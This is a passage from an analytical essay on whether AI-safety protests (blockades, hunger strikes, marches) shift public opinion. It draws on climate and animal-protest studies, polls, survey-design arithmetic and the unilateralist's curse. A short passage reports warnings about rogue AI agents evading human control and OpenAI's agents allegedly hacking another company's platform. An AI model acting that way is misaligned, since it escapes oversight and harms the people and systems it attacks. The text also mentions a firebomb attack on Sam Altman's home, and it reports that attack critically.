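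Other experiments also show damage to the cause. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* (Fuller and colleagues, 2025) tested actions that included blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure. These reduced support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax, and more extreme actions reduced it further. A preregistered experiment with more than 11,000 people in Germany, summarised on the research page *Pillar 2 political actors*, found that disruptive tactics lowered both support for the protests and awareness of climate change.

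News reports sometimes oversimplify these findings. EHN's *Climate protests may shape politics more than you think* summarises a review of 50 studies by claiming that climate protests change opinion "without triggering backlash". That is defensible about support for the climate cause, where results are mixed, but wrong about the activists, whom the public usually likes less after a disruptive protest.

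### What radical groups do for moderate ones

The sociologist Herbert Haines named the radical flank effect in 1984, after finding that white donors gave more money to moderate Black organisations in the 1960s as more radical ones grew. It is hard to tell from this kind of history whether the radicals' growth or the donations came first, because activists may turn to radical tactics when moderates are getting all the support.

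Simpson and colleagues used experiments to establish the direction of causation. After reading about the first animal rights group, every participant read the same description of a second, moderate one. Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 when the first group had used radical tactics and 5.01 when it had not. In a repeat with 1,656 people and two invented climate groups, radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate one from about 69 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Participants saw the moderates as less radical when the other group was radical, so they identified with them more and supported them more. In both experiments the gain was about a seventh of a standard deviation, much smaller than the radical group's loss of support. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

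The radicals' tactics produced this contrast, while their aims had almost no effect on support for the moderates. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders trust what a group has done more than what it says it wants.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design also favoured a positive result. People read about the two groups one after the other, which invites comparison. Someone who hears about a blockade and a petition months apart may remember only that both were about the climate. Later experiments have been less consistent. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, gave 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States a fake newspaper article about a protest. In the British study, a radical flank raised support for the moderates, but in the American one it only lowered support for the radicals. Fuller and colleagues found no benefit to a moderate group.

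The largest recent study, *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026), examined whether news coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, changed attitudes to Fridays for Future, which organised school strikes and authorised marches. It used a language model, checked against human raters, to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 readers' comments.

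For every ten extra articles in the previous 30 days, the odds that a new article was more favourable to Fridays for Future were 20 per cent higher if the ten were about Last Generation than if they were about Fridays for Future. Most of that gap arose because journalists became less favourable to Fridays for Future as they wrote more about it. Reports on road blockades didn't make them more favourable.

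Ten extra articles about Last Generation were associated with 7 per cent higher odds of a more favourable comment about Fridays for Future on a left-leaning site, and 5 per cent lower odds on a right-leaning one. Neither site showed a lasting benefit to the more moderate group, and over the long run coverage of Last Generation slightly slowed the growth of support among left-leaning commenters. Commenters are more partisan than most readers, and nearly all the comments came from two newspapers, so the political split in the general public is probably milder.

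### Why the results differ

Experiments that use written scenarios tend to find less favourable effects from disruption than surveys taken around real protests. In an experiment, every participant reads about the protest and gives an opinion minutes later. James Özden of Social Change Lab points out that this removes the main advantage of radical action, which is that many more people hear about it. He argues in *Feinberg et al., 2020* that a blockade may persuade each reader less than a march does but reach far more readers. The larger audience helps only if the average reader moves at least slightly towards the cause, and it makes the loss of support bigger if the average reader moves away.

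In April 2023 the group Animal Rising ran onto the course of the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, and delayed the start. More than 400 articles mentioned the group in a single day, and sign-ups and donations rose sharply, according to Rogers, Özden and colleagues. But in the first survey afterwards, the more people had heard about the protest, the less they agreed that society's relationship with animals was broken. This pattern held only among people who already had unfavourable attitudes, but they far outnumbered the sympathisers who became more supportive.

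Six months later, the researchers questioned 1,356 people again and found that both the damage and the extra thought people had been giving to animal welfare had largely gone, according to Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*. In *Short and Long-Term Effects of Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*, Ostarek, Klein and colleagues (2025) suggest that the early backlash might be a necessary setback on the way to better attitudes. Their main evidence shows only that the protest's effect on opinion disappeared while attitudes to animals were improving for reasons the study could not identify. Any lasting gain was in recruits and money.

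The effects of violent protest are clearer than those of disruptive protest. Omar Wasow compared American counties near different kinds of Black-led protest in the 1960s. Counties near non-violent protests had a 1.6 to 2.5 per cent higher Democratic share of the presidential vote, according to a summary by PoliSciData. Violence by protesters in 1968 probably moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans. The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying these findings directly to the present, because the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive and happened near a peak of racial tension.

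R Street's *When Protest Works and When It Backfires* reports that support for Spain's 15-M movement against austerity fell from 65 to 53 per cent when its protests turned violent. A 2021 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments by Orazani and colleagues, discussed in the critical review *Do protests work?*, found that non-violent protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while violent protest had no clear effect. *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, by Gethin and Pons, tracked national protest waves through internet searches, surveys, election results and the behaviour of politicians. Most waves produced a burst of online activity and very little else, and backlash was rare unless protesters became violent. The exception was the Black Lives Matter movement after the murder of George Floyd, which increased support for the Democrats and prompted legislators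 to act on race. Gethin and Pons take this as a sign that rule-breaking protest has more impact than orderly marches, but the Floyd protests are a single, uniquely large case.

How well people already know the cause may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Britons had heard a lot about climate change before Just Stop Oil existed, so the group had little room to raise concern. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* (Brehm and Gruhl, 2024) found that concern in Germany rose after protests, including confrontational ones, and that protests worked best before most people were alert to the problem.

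Protesters also hope to anger the public less by blocking oil depots, which inconveniences an oil company, rather than motorways, which inconveniences people driving to work. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss* reports that Social Change Lab polled the public when Just Stop Oil blockaded depots in April 2022 and found no loss of support for climate policy. Social Change Lab found the small negative association after the M25 blockade, and it speculated that the choice of target explained the difference. But the motorway result could be due to chance, and the depot blockades also involved more people, so the comparison suggests only weakly that the target matters.

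Finally, people judge a tactic partly by whether they like the cause. In a Dutch experiment, De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem found more public support for the same protest action when the movement criticised environmental policy than when it supported such policy. The *Daily Mail*, whose writers routinely called Just Stop Oil "eco-zealots", described a man who sawed down traffic-pollution cameras in London as a "masked maverick".

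### How far this carries over to AI

The finding about attention, including its drawbacks, probably applies best to AI protests. A blockade of OpenAI or Anthropic can get a few dozen people into the news, but Just Stop Oil's experience suggests that most of the audience will remember the blockade and not the argument. Samin saw the same problem in the hunger strikes. It may be harder for AI protesters than it was for Just Stop Oil, whose name stated its demand and who didn't have to explain an idea like recursive self-improvement.

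AI protesters will probably also become less popular after a blockade. Blocking a company's entrance might soften the reaction, because the target is directly linked to the protesters' complaint and the blockade delays employees rather than commuters. This is a guess, since the best evidence for it is the uncertain comparison between protests at oil depots and on the M25.

In the animal rights experiment, radical aims reduced support for the fictional group about twice as much as radical tactics did. If people react to AI protest in the same way, Stop AI's written proposal to destroy today's leading models may harm the group more than its blockades do. It could then avoid some of that harm by campaigning on its newer, narrower demand, even if it continued the blockades.

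The climate evidence is discouraging for Stop AI's hope that arrests will impress the public. Only 29 per cent of Britons in 2023 favoured prison for non-violent but disruptive protest, but a majority polled in 2024 welcomed the actual sentences given to Just Stop Oil protesters. Joly and co-authors found that people reacted no differently when bystanders took the law into their own hands against the protesters. Wasow found that repression of non-violent civil rights protesters helped their cause. But those protesters were seeking rights that other Americans already had, and they faced beatings and police dogs, which are far harsher than Kaufmyn's two-week sentence for blocking a closed office.

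The effect of blockades on support for the cause is much harder to predict. Most of the national protest waves that Gethin and Pons studied had little effect on political views, so a protest by 20 people outside an office in San Francisco will most likely have no effect that a survey could detect. If an AI protest did reach a large audience, opinion might move further than it has on climate, because fewer people have settled views about superintelligence. This is a guess, and the direction of any shift is also uncertain. Brehm and Gruhl's results would suggest that support would rise, since most people are not yet alert to the danger, but the Grand National protest suggests that it would fall, at least for a few months, among people who start out unsympathetic. Feinberg and colleagues have proposed that a little-known movement might begin with extreme action to get noticed and moderate later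 to keep its support. This strategy is appealing for AI protesters, but the experiments didn't test it.

Just Stop Oil's M25 blockade may have slightly increased support for Friends of the Earth, but Stop AI is unlikely to do the same for PauseAI. Half of Britain already supported Friends of the Earth before the blockade, so people had a moderate group in mind to compare with the radicals. Social Change Lab thought the effect might work best in large movements where the difference between factions is plain. People who first hear of PauseAI and Stop AI in the same news story may well treat them as one group, since their names mean nearly the same thing. This is also a guess, but it follows from how the contrast is supposed to work.

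PauseAI may benefit more from radical protest if it keeps its distance from the radicals. Simpson and colleagues expect a positive effect on moderates to grow when they openly dissociate themselves from radicals, and to shrink when opponents succeed in tying the two together. They didn't test either prediction. PauseAI has kept its distance since its leaders turned Kirchner and Reichstadter away. After the firebomb at Altman's home, some Silicon Valley figures blamed AI critics in general, much as ministers had tied Labour to Just Stop Oil. Because violence produces the most consistent backlash in the research, an attack by one person who belonged to neither group could hurt PauseAI more than years of sit-ins by Stop AI.

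AI protesters are trying to prevent a future harm, which has no good parallel in these studies. Climate campaigners can point to floods and heatwaves, and animal campaigners to farms that exist today. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support* (2020), Feinberg and colleagues accept that the public probably sees some extreme actions as justified. People might find disruption harder to justify when the disaster is a forecast, but nobody has directly compared protests against present and future harms.

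A few AI companies could in principle grant part of what the protesters want even if the protests don't persuade the public. Studies of public opinion don't measure the effect of direct pressure on companies. The closest evidence comes from animal campaigners, who have targeted companies for years. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* concludes from their record that protests show promise as a way to pressure companies, but that there is too little evidence to say they reliably win concessions.

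## What the protests have done to public views of AI risk

Nobody seems to have directly measured how AI protests affect public opinion. No published experiment appears to have tested how people respond to coverage of a blockade or hunger strike at an AI company, and no pollster appears to have asked whether the public approves of Stop AI, PauseAI, the hunger strikes or the attack on Sam Altman's home.

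Indirect evidence suggests that the protests have had little or no effect on national opinion so far. This evidence comes from a few studies of how people respond to warnings about AI, and from polls that can be compared with the dates of the protests. Worry about AI has risen and fallen at times that don't match the protests, and few people are likely to have heard of most of them. But the polls are too small to rule out an effect of one or two percentage points, and one point is more than two and a half million American adults.

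### Experiments on the message

Social Change Lab, the research group that studied the M25 blockade, has come closest to addressing how the protests affect public views of AI risk. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, an appeal for research funding on Manifund, the group wrote that "virtually no empirical research exists" on how to mobilise people over AI governance. It argued that most people worry about AI and favour regulation, but few of them join a campaign. It proposed to test whether messages about different harms, such as job losses, AI warfare or extinction, would make people more willing to sign a petition or join a group.

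In March 2026 the group ran a preregistered, randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, measuring how willing they were to act after reading about AI harms. Extinction scored 14 out of 100, the lowest of all the harms, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post that argues campaigners should open with something else.

This suggests that the central message of Stop AI and the hunger strikers is the one least likely to bring in recruits. But the trial tested only written descriptions. Seeing a person who has not eaten for ten days may convey something that a paragraph about extinction can't, and nobody has tested that.

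Newcomers can become more worried about extinction when they hear the argument at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

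The attendees had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and the surveys cannot show whether the change lasted. The people at Harvard also heard the case for the danger and an exchange about it, whereas someone who reads a news item about a hunger strike usually gets a sentence or two.

### Fear of extinction from 2023 to 2025

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth. In April 2023, 46 per cent of the 20,810 adults polled were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The share was 43 per cent that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36 per cent the following winter, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* It was 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent in June (YouGov, 2025).

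| YouGov survey | Concerned that AI will end the human race | Main protests since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | None yet |
| November 2023 | 43% | PauseAI's first lawful protests |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | A lawful rally at OpenAI, then Stop AI's first blockades |
| March 2025 | 37% | The blockade of OpenAI on 22 February |
| June 2025 | 43% | None of the main actions |

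Concern was lowest in the months when Stop AI was blockading OpenAI. It recovered after the blockades ended and before Reichstadter and Trazzi began their hunger strikes. Hardly anyone in these surveys may have heard of the blockades, which is a simpler explanation than that the blockades reassured people or alarmed them after a delay.

The series is hard to extend into 2026 because the polls worded their questions differently. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* puts concern at 41 per cent, but the question was about "a technology" ending the human race, which could also mean nuclear weapons. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. That is 30 points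 above YouGov's last figure, but a respondent can agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival without worrying much that it will end the human race. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the wording.

Far fewer people accept the protesters' strongest claim. A few months earlier, YouGov (2026) asked Americans, without naming Eliezer Yudkowsky, whether they agreed with his statement that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence. Twenty-two per cent agreed and 50 per cent disagreed. Most Americans evidently think AI might be very dangerous, but few think it is certain to kill them.

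Their views on policy are similarly moderate. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, which is close to what PauseAI asks for. Another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. Stop AI's call for a permanent ban is probably less popular than either position, though neither pollster seems to have asked about one.

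### Wider views of AI

Pew Research Center has asked a broader question nearly every year, about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023. That entire rise came before anyone had blockaded an AI company. The share has since stayed between 50 and 52 per cent, through all the blockades, hunger strikes and marches that took place during the survey period.

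The overall share has stayed steady, but views have changed considerably within age groups. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent. Protests could explain both changes only if they had raised concern in the younger group while lowering it in the older one. Worry about jobs is a likelier cause of the rise among under-30s, since the share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent over the same two years.

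The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Young adults again changed most, from 36 per cent in 2025 to 47 per cent in 2026. Gallup's annual figures are too far apart to link the rise to any particular protest.

Quinnipiac published polls on 30 March and 30 September 2026, before and after the attack on Altman's home, Kaufmyn's conviction and jail term, the July march and the Washington occupation. In September, 53 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from March. A large gain for the protesters' cause or a large backlash would probably have changed that figure, unless the two cancelled out. But the question was about daily life, so it could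 have missed a change in people's fear of extinction.

Views on the pace of AI also stayed broadly similar. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, it found 65 per cent on a similar question. Labow (2026) reported 64 per cent from a late September survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.

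The public therefore already agrees with much of what the protesters want. The Quinnipiac poll found 86 per cent support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Trazzi told Transformer that the task was less to convince people than to tell them they have a voice and can use it with their representatives. If he is right, the polls above do not measure the relevant effect, because a protest could make people more willing to write to a senator without changing what they think of AI.

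### Other reasons for people to worry

Fear of job losses is the strongest competing explanation for growing worry about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. That 14-point rise is much larger than any change in the national figures on extinction. Fortune (2026) attributed part of the public's hostility to a wave of predictions about the job market, and mentioned Anthropic's finding that AI could in theory take over most tasks in business, finance, coding and law.

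Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) also cites electricity prices, the environment and the enrichment of the wealthy. Data centres make some of these worries local. In the YouGov survey that included Yudkowsky's claim, 60 per cent of Americans opposed building data centres in their own communities.

Warnings from inside the industry fit the fear that AI could escape human control better than the protests do. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, and company leaders called for a slowdown. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, wrote that the risk of powerful models evading human control had been "emerging as a more pressing concern", and noted that even the leaders of the companies building them wanted to slow down. Quinnipiac introduced its September results as coming after recent warnings about rogue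 AI agents, two months after OpenAI's agents had allegedly hacked another company's platform. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presented its findings as following a week of warnings about the technology. None of the three introduced its results by mentioning a protest.

Polls taken before and after September could not separate the effect of Reichstadter's fast at City Hall that month from that of Coxon's resignation or the leaders' appeals. The appeals reached far more people, and the leaders had something to lose by making them.

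Protest could still have affected public views indirectly, by influencing employees and executives whose warnings then influenced everybody else. Coxon joined the crowd outside Anthropic in November, two months after leaving, which shows that he sympathised with the protesters by then but not that an earlier protest contributed to his departure. Interviews with people who resigned would be a better way to find out whether protests influenced them than another poll.

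### How many people the protests reached

AI protests are small. Futurism counted nearly 200 people at the San Francisco march in March 2026, which Trazzi called "the biggest AI safety protest in US history". PauseAI's largest protest, in London that February, drew about 300. The demonstration on the day of Anthropic's share sale drew over 100, and hundreds marched in San Francisco in July. For comparison, 10 per cent of Americans surveyed for YouGov's *Protests* (2026) said they had attended a protest in the past year, which would be roughly 27 million adults.

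Small protests can reach a large audience through the press, but they often don't. The clearest failure is Kaufmyn's press conference on the first morning of her trial. Stop AI emailed a press release, but Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. Kaufmyn thought many people were probably watching the livestream. Gazetteer SF described the group's online presence as "meager" and its organisers as hard to reach.

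Stop AI had made national news the previous December over Kirchner's disappearance, so the most widely reported story about the group concerned a possible threat to kill people.

Callender's hunger strike got better coverage than the press conference. Within a week, Davis, Ferreira and TechSpot had covered it for readers interested in technology, and a Ukrainian site had picked it up. A lone hunger striker gives reporters a continuing story with a new number every day, unlike an hour-long press conference on the steps of City Hall.

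Most of the coverage states what the protesters want. Davis explained that Callender wanted Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, TechSpot put the "AI might kill everyone" warning in its headline, and KQED reported that some of the November protesters wanted a ban on AI systems that build their own successors. This looks better than the coverage of Just Stop Oil, which seldom mentioned oil licences. But a handful of articles is weaker evidence than Berglund and colleagues' systematic count, and most of these come from local reporters and technology writers, who have more reason to explain the issue than a national tabloid does.

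The reasoning behind the demands comes through much less clearly. Futurism quoted Trazzi's claim that self-improving AI could lead to human extinction, then suggested that whether Claude will start killing people "may be beside the point", since the American military was already using it to pick targets. Davis called recursive self-improvement "theoretical". KQED gave readers a better reason to take the demand seriously by quoting Anthropic's own view that recursive self-improvement could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

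Some articles are mainly about tactics. Ferreira's headline is about a protester who threatens to continue for more than 40 days and target OpenAI next, and Pho asked whether the AI safety movement was ready for drastic measures. The local television station KTVU covered the November protest in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026). In the summary of that report, KTVU said that AI researchers and community members demonstrated on the day of the debut, but did not explain why.

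### Why ordinary polls would miss an effect

Suppose a pollster wants to know whether a protest changed the share of people who think AI is moving too fast. The usual method is to survey one random sample before the protest and a different one afterwards. Each sample must contain about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

people, where p is the share who hold the opinion and d is the change the pollster hopes to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real change. If opinion is near 50 per cent, detecting a shift of two points takes about 9,800 people in each survey.

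Polls on AI are much smaller than that. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults, and comparing two simple random samples of that size could reliably detect a change of a little over four points. Weighting the answers to match the population makes the estimates less precise, so the detectable change is closer to six points, based on AP-NORC's published margin of error of 2.9 points. For YouGov's surveys of about 1,100 people, it is about six points even before weighting.

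A protest's effect on national opinion depends on how many people hear about it as well as on how much it moves them. If 5 per cent of adults heard about a hunger strike and it moved their opinion by ten points, the national figure would move by half a point. Detecting a half-point change takes samples 16 times larger than detecting a two-point change, or about 157,000 people each. With weighting like AP-NORC's, each sample would need nearly 300,000.

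It is generous to assume that 5 per cent of American adults heard about a protest and that it moved their views by ten points. Five per cent is about 13 million people, many more than are likely to have heard of Stop AI's press conference. Ten points is about four times the rise in support for Friends of the Earth around the M25 blockade. If 1 per cent heard about a protest and it moved them by five points, each survey would need more than 15 million people to detect the change.

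It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and see an effect that isn't there. In October 2025, 29 per cent of the people questioned for YouGov's *Protests* (2025) said they had ever attended a protest. Six months later the figure was 23 per cent. The true share could hardly have fallen that far, so most of the drop must come from who happened to answer, or from how they remembered and understood the question. The drop is as large as the rise in fear of extinction between March and June 2025, and as the fall in May 2026 in the share who thought AI was moving too fast. If somebody had held a hunger strike during either period, campaigners or their critics could easily have claimed that it caused the six-point change in opinion.

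Our World in Data notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI measure opinion at only one point in time, and that long-run data are rare. An organiser who wanted to check a protest's effect would often find no earlier survey with the same wording to compare against.

### A cheaper way to find out

Researchers could get much further by interviewing the same people twice. People's opinions are fairly stable, so changes stand out more clearly when each person is compared with their own earlier answer. A study of an announced protest could work like this:

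1. Before the protest, ask about 4,700 members of a survey panel how worried they are about AI.
2. A week after it, ask them whether they heard about it and what they think the protesters wanted. If 5 per cent heard about it, that gives about 235 people.
3. Ask those people the original questions again, along with 235 similar people who didn't hear about it, and compare how much each group changed.

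If people's answers in the two rounds correlate at 0.7, groups of this size are enough to detect a ten-point difference. The study would need fewer than 10,000 short interviews, compared with more than 300,000 for the two national samples.

The first step is easier than it sounds because protesters often announce their plans in advance. Stop AI gave the date and time of its first sit-in. Pew already surveys a standing panel of Americans. The second step needs a direct question about the protest. YouGov (2026) tracks which news story Britons have heard most about in the past week, but almost no one would name a small protest.

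The weakness of this design is that people who hear about a hunger strike at Anthropic are likely to follow AI news, so their views might have changed anyway after hearing about resignations and runaway agents. Asking what else they had heard would help, but an experiment would solve the problem. Researchers could show a random half of their participants a real news report on the protest and the other half an unrelated report, then ask both groups about AI risk, approval of the protesters and willingness to contact a politician. If researchers also interviewed participants beforehand, about 235 people in each half would again be enough to detect a ten-point difference.

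An experiment of this kind measures how an article affects people who are made to read it, and a survey can estimate how many people heard about the protest. Multiplying the two gives a rough national effect without a national opinion poll. Social Change Lab has done much of this in its climate work. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK* describes three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each. Questioning people again some months later, as researchers did after the Grand National protest, would also show whether any effect lasts.

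### What insiders say about their own standing

Some people who work on AI safety worry less about the public than about officials and companies, who might come to see all critics of AI as cranks. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued in September 2025 that a popular movement "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters", as quoted in Transformer.

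Leicht's other objection is that a mass movement can't change its demands quickly enough. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he gives the example of a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level or a training limit of 10^25 operations, which he thinks "would be basically unworkable today". PauseAI's 2024 proposal uses both thresholds. Companies passed GPT-4's level long ago, so a campaigner still seeking a pause there would be asking lawmakers to undo years of development. Leicht's criticism applies less to a conditional pause or a ban on recursive self-improvement, because neither depends on a particular model's capabilities.

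Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI safety, feared that an alliance with the broader anti-AI movement would bring in passionate people who understood the problem poorly. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US worried that AI could become a partisan issue, as climate change has in the United States. So far AI has been less partisan. In the AP-NORC survey, majorities in both parties thought AI was developing too fast, though the gap between Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) was wide.

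These are predictions about what protest might do, and none of these people describes losing a meeting, a grant or a vote because of a blockade or a fast. Stuart Russell testified at Kaufmyn's trial, and David Krueger spoke at her press conference and at the November protest. This is some evidence against the predictions, since researchers who thought that appearing beside Stop AI would ruin their reputations would presumably have stayed away. But people with the most to lose by association are the least likely to turn up or to explain in public why they didn't.

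Access to officials has also proved less valuable than it once seemed. Transformer credits this access with influencing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the creation of Britain's AI Security Institute, but the Trump administration later rescinded the order. Safety advocates who avoid protest to protect their influence can still lose it in an election.

Company employees have said even less publicly. Trazzi and Callender both reported sympathetic conversations with staff, but those employees spoke to protesters, not to their managers or the press. An anonymous survey of one company's staff before and after a protest outside its offices would be more informative.

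The attack on Altman's home had the most visible effect on the standing of AI's critics. Within days, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some Silicon Valley figures were blaming them for it. Altman was more conciliatory, writing that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" while asking people to de-escalate, according to Fortune (2026). Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asked in reply who had inflamed the debate in the first place. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) called the attacks a potential turning point in the backlash, but found no clear trend of AI-related violence.

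Only a small share of the public probably approved of the attack on Sam Altman's house. In a survey published in January, PRRI (2026), an American polling organisation, found that only 7 per cent of Americans thought damaging property could be justified as a form of protest. *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (Roytburg, 2026) described a generational divide in online reactions, but people who post about an attack are not a random sample of their generation.

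Politicians appear to have said little about whether the protests changed how voters or colleagues see them. President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centres had become prominent in major races before the midterm elections. In the AP-NORC survey, 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one. A candidate could gain from taking up the protesters' concerns, but voters angry about a nearby data centre are easier to win over than those who fear extinction.

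## Does one person's escalation invite the unilateralist objection?

One person can start a hunger strike alone, but if it makes the fear of superintelligence look ridiculous, it hurts everyone who campaigns on the issue. Samin had this in mind in 2025 when he said that individuals should give weight to the wider movement's view of a strike. His complaint is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which an act happens too often when any one of many well-meaning people can do it alone, because the person who goes ahead is usually the one who overrates it most.

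The unilateralist objection is strongest against violence and weakest against lawful rallies. It gives someone considering a fast or a blockade good reason to consult other campaigners first and to distrust their own judgement if they alone favour the action, but it doesn't settle what to do if the others disagree.

### The arithmetic of acting alone

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everybody, and any one of them can carry out some initiative without the others' help or consent. In one example, each of twenty countries can cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead because it thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and the planet cools.

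The initiative has a true value, V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Nobody knows V*. Each person makes an estimate, which equals V* plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If there are N people whose errors are independent, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

where F(x) is the probability that one person's error is x or less.

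Suppose the initiative is harmful, with a true value of −1, and people's errors in estimating that value are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each person goes ahead by mistake only if their error exceeds +1, which has a probability of 0.16. If only one person can act, the initiative therefore happens with probability 0.16. If five people can act, the probability that they all hold back is 0.84 to the power of five, or 0.42, so the initiative happens with probability 0.58. With ten people, that probability is 0.82.

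Nobody in this example is selfish or reckless, and each person is as likely to underrate the initiative as to overrate it. The average of the five estimates would be negative about 99 times in 100, but the initiative goes ahead if even one estimate is positive. The more people there are, the further the highest estimate is likely to be above the true value. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overrated the goods.

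The risk among five people would fall back to 0.16 if each went ahead only when their estimate was above about 0.83, instead of above zero. Even then, if the initiative were really worth +1, at least one of the five would still carry it out more than 98 per cent of the time. For a more general case, in which the true values of initiatives vary around zero, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

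### Three remedies and some exceptions

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position reduce their likelihood of acting alone by enough to cancel the bias. The simplest way to do this is to share information and reasons with the others. But that takes time, people can't always find out who else is considering the same act, and many disagreements remain after a full discussion.

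People can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone. A careful bidder at an auction asks what the goods are probably worth if everyone else has bid less. Similarly, someone considering an initiative can suppose that their estimate of its value is the highest and that everyone else has decided against it, then ask whether it still looks like a good idea. To do this properly they need a rough idea of how many others there are, and few people can do the calculation.

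The remaining remedy is to keep one's own opinion but leave the decision to the group, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". They suggest that people follow existing laws and customs if general obedience to them would cancel the bias. Where no such laws or customs exist, people should press for a majority vote and respect the result, or try to predict the result if a vote is impossible. In the example with five people, a majority would approve the harmful initiative only about 3 per cent of the time. Even letting the tallest person decide would bring the risk back to 16 per cent.

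Scientists have used this kind of remedy. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety together. The moratorium held until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines the following February.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who defied nearly everybody else. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them would do harm. If he had imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that unilateral successes may be easier to remember than failures,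 and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included people without access to the papers. They also accept that where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the curse may bring the number of unilateral acts closer to the right level, so more conformity would make things worse.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the mathematician Stuart Armstrong argues that society often limits the curse without individuals having to guard against it. He says most entrepreneurs are too optimistic about their own ideas, but a market economy benefits from having them try. A chemist who finds a promising but possibly harmful molecule should usually send it on, because later stages of drug testing are meant to catch the dangers. Armstrong sees politics the same way, as a system that makes use of people's biases. He thinks people most need to guard against the curse when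 there is a small chance of disaster, when regulation is weak, and when a technology is new.

Armstrong's argument helps protesters more than it helps their critics. If a protest is a bad idea, reporters can ignore it, police can clear it and voters can reject its demands. But politics cannot reverse some harms, above all a death.

### Rallies, fasts, blockades and attacks

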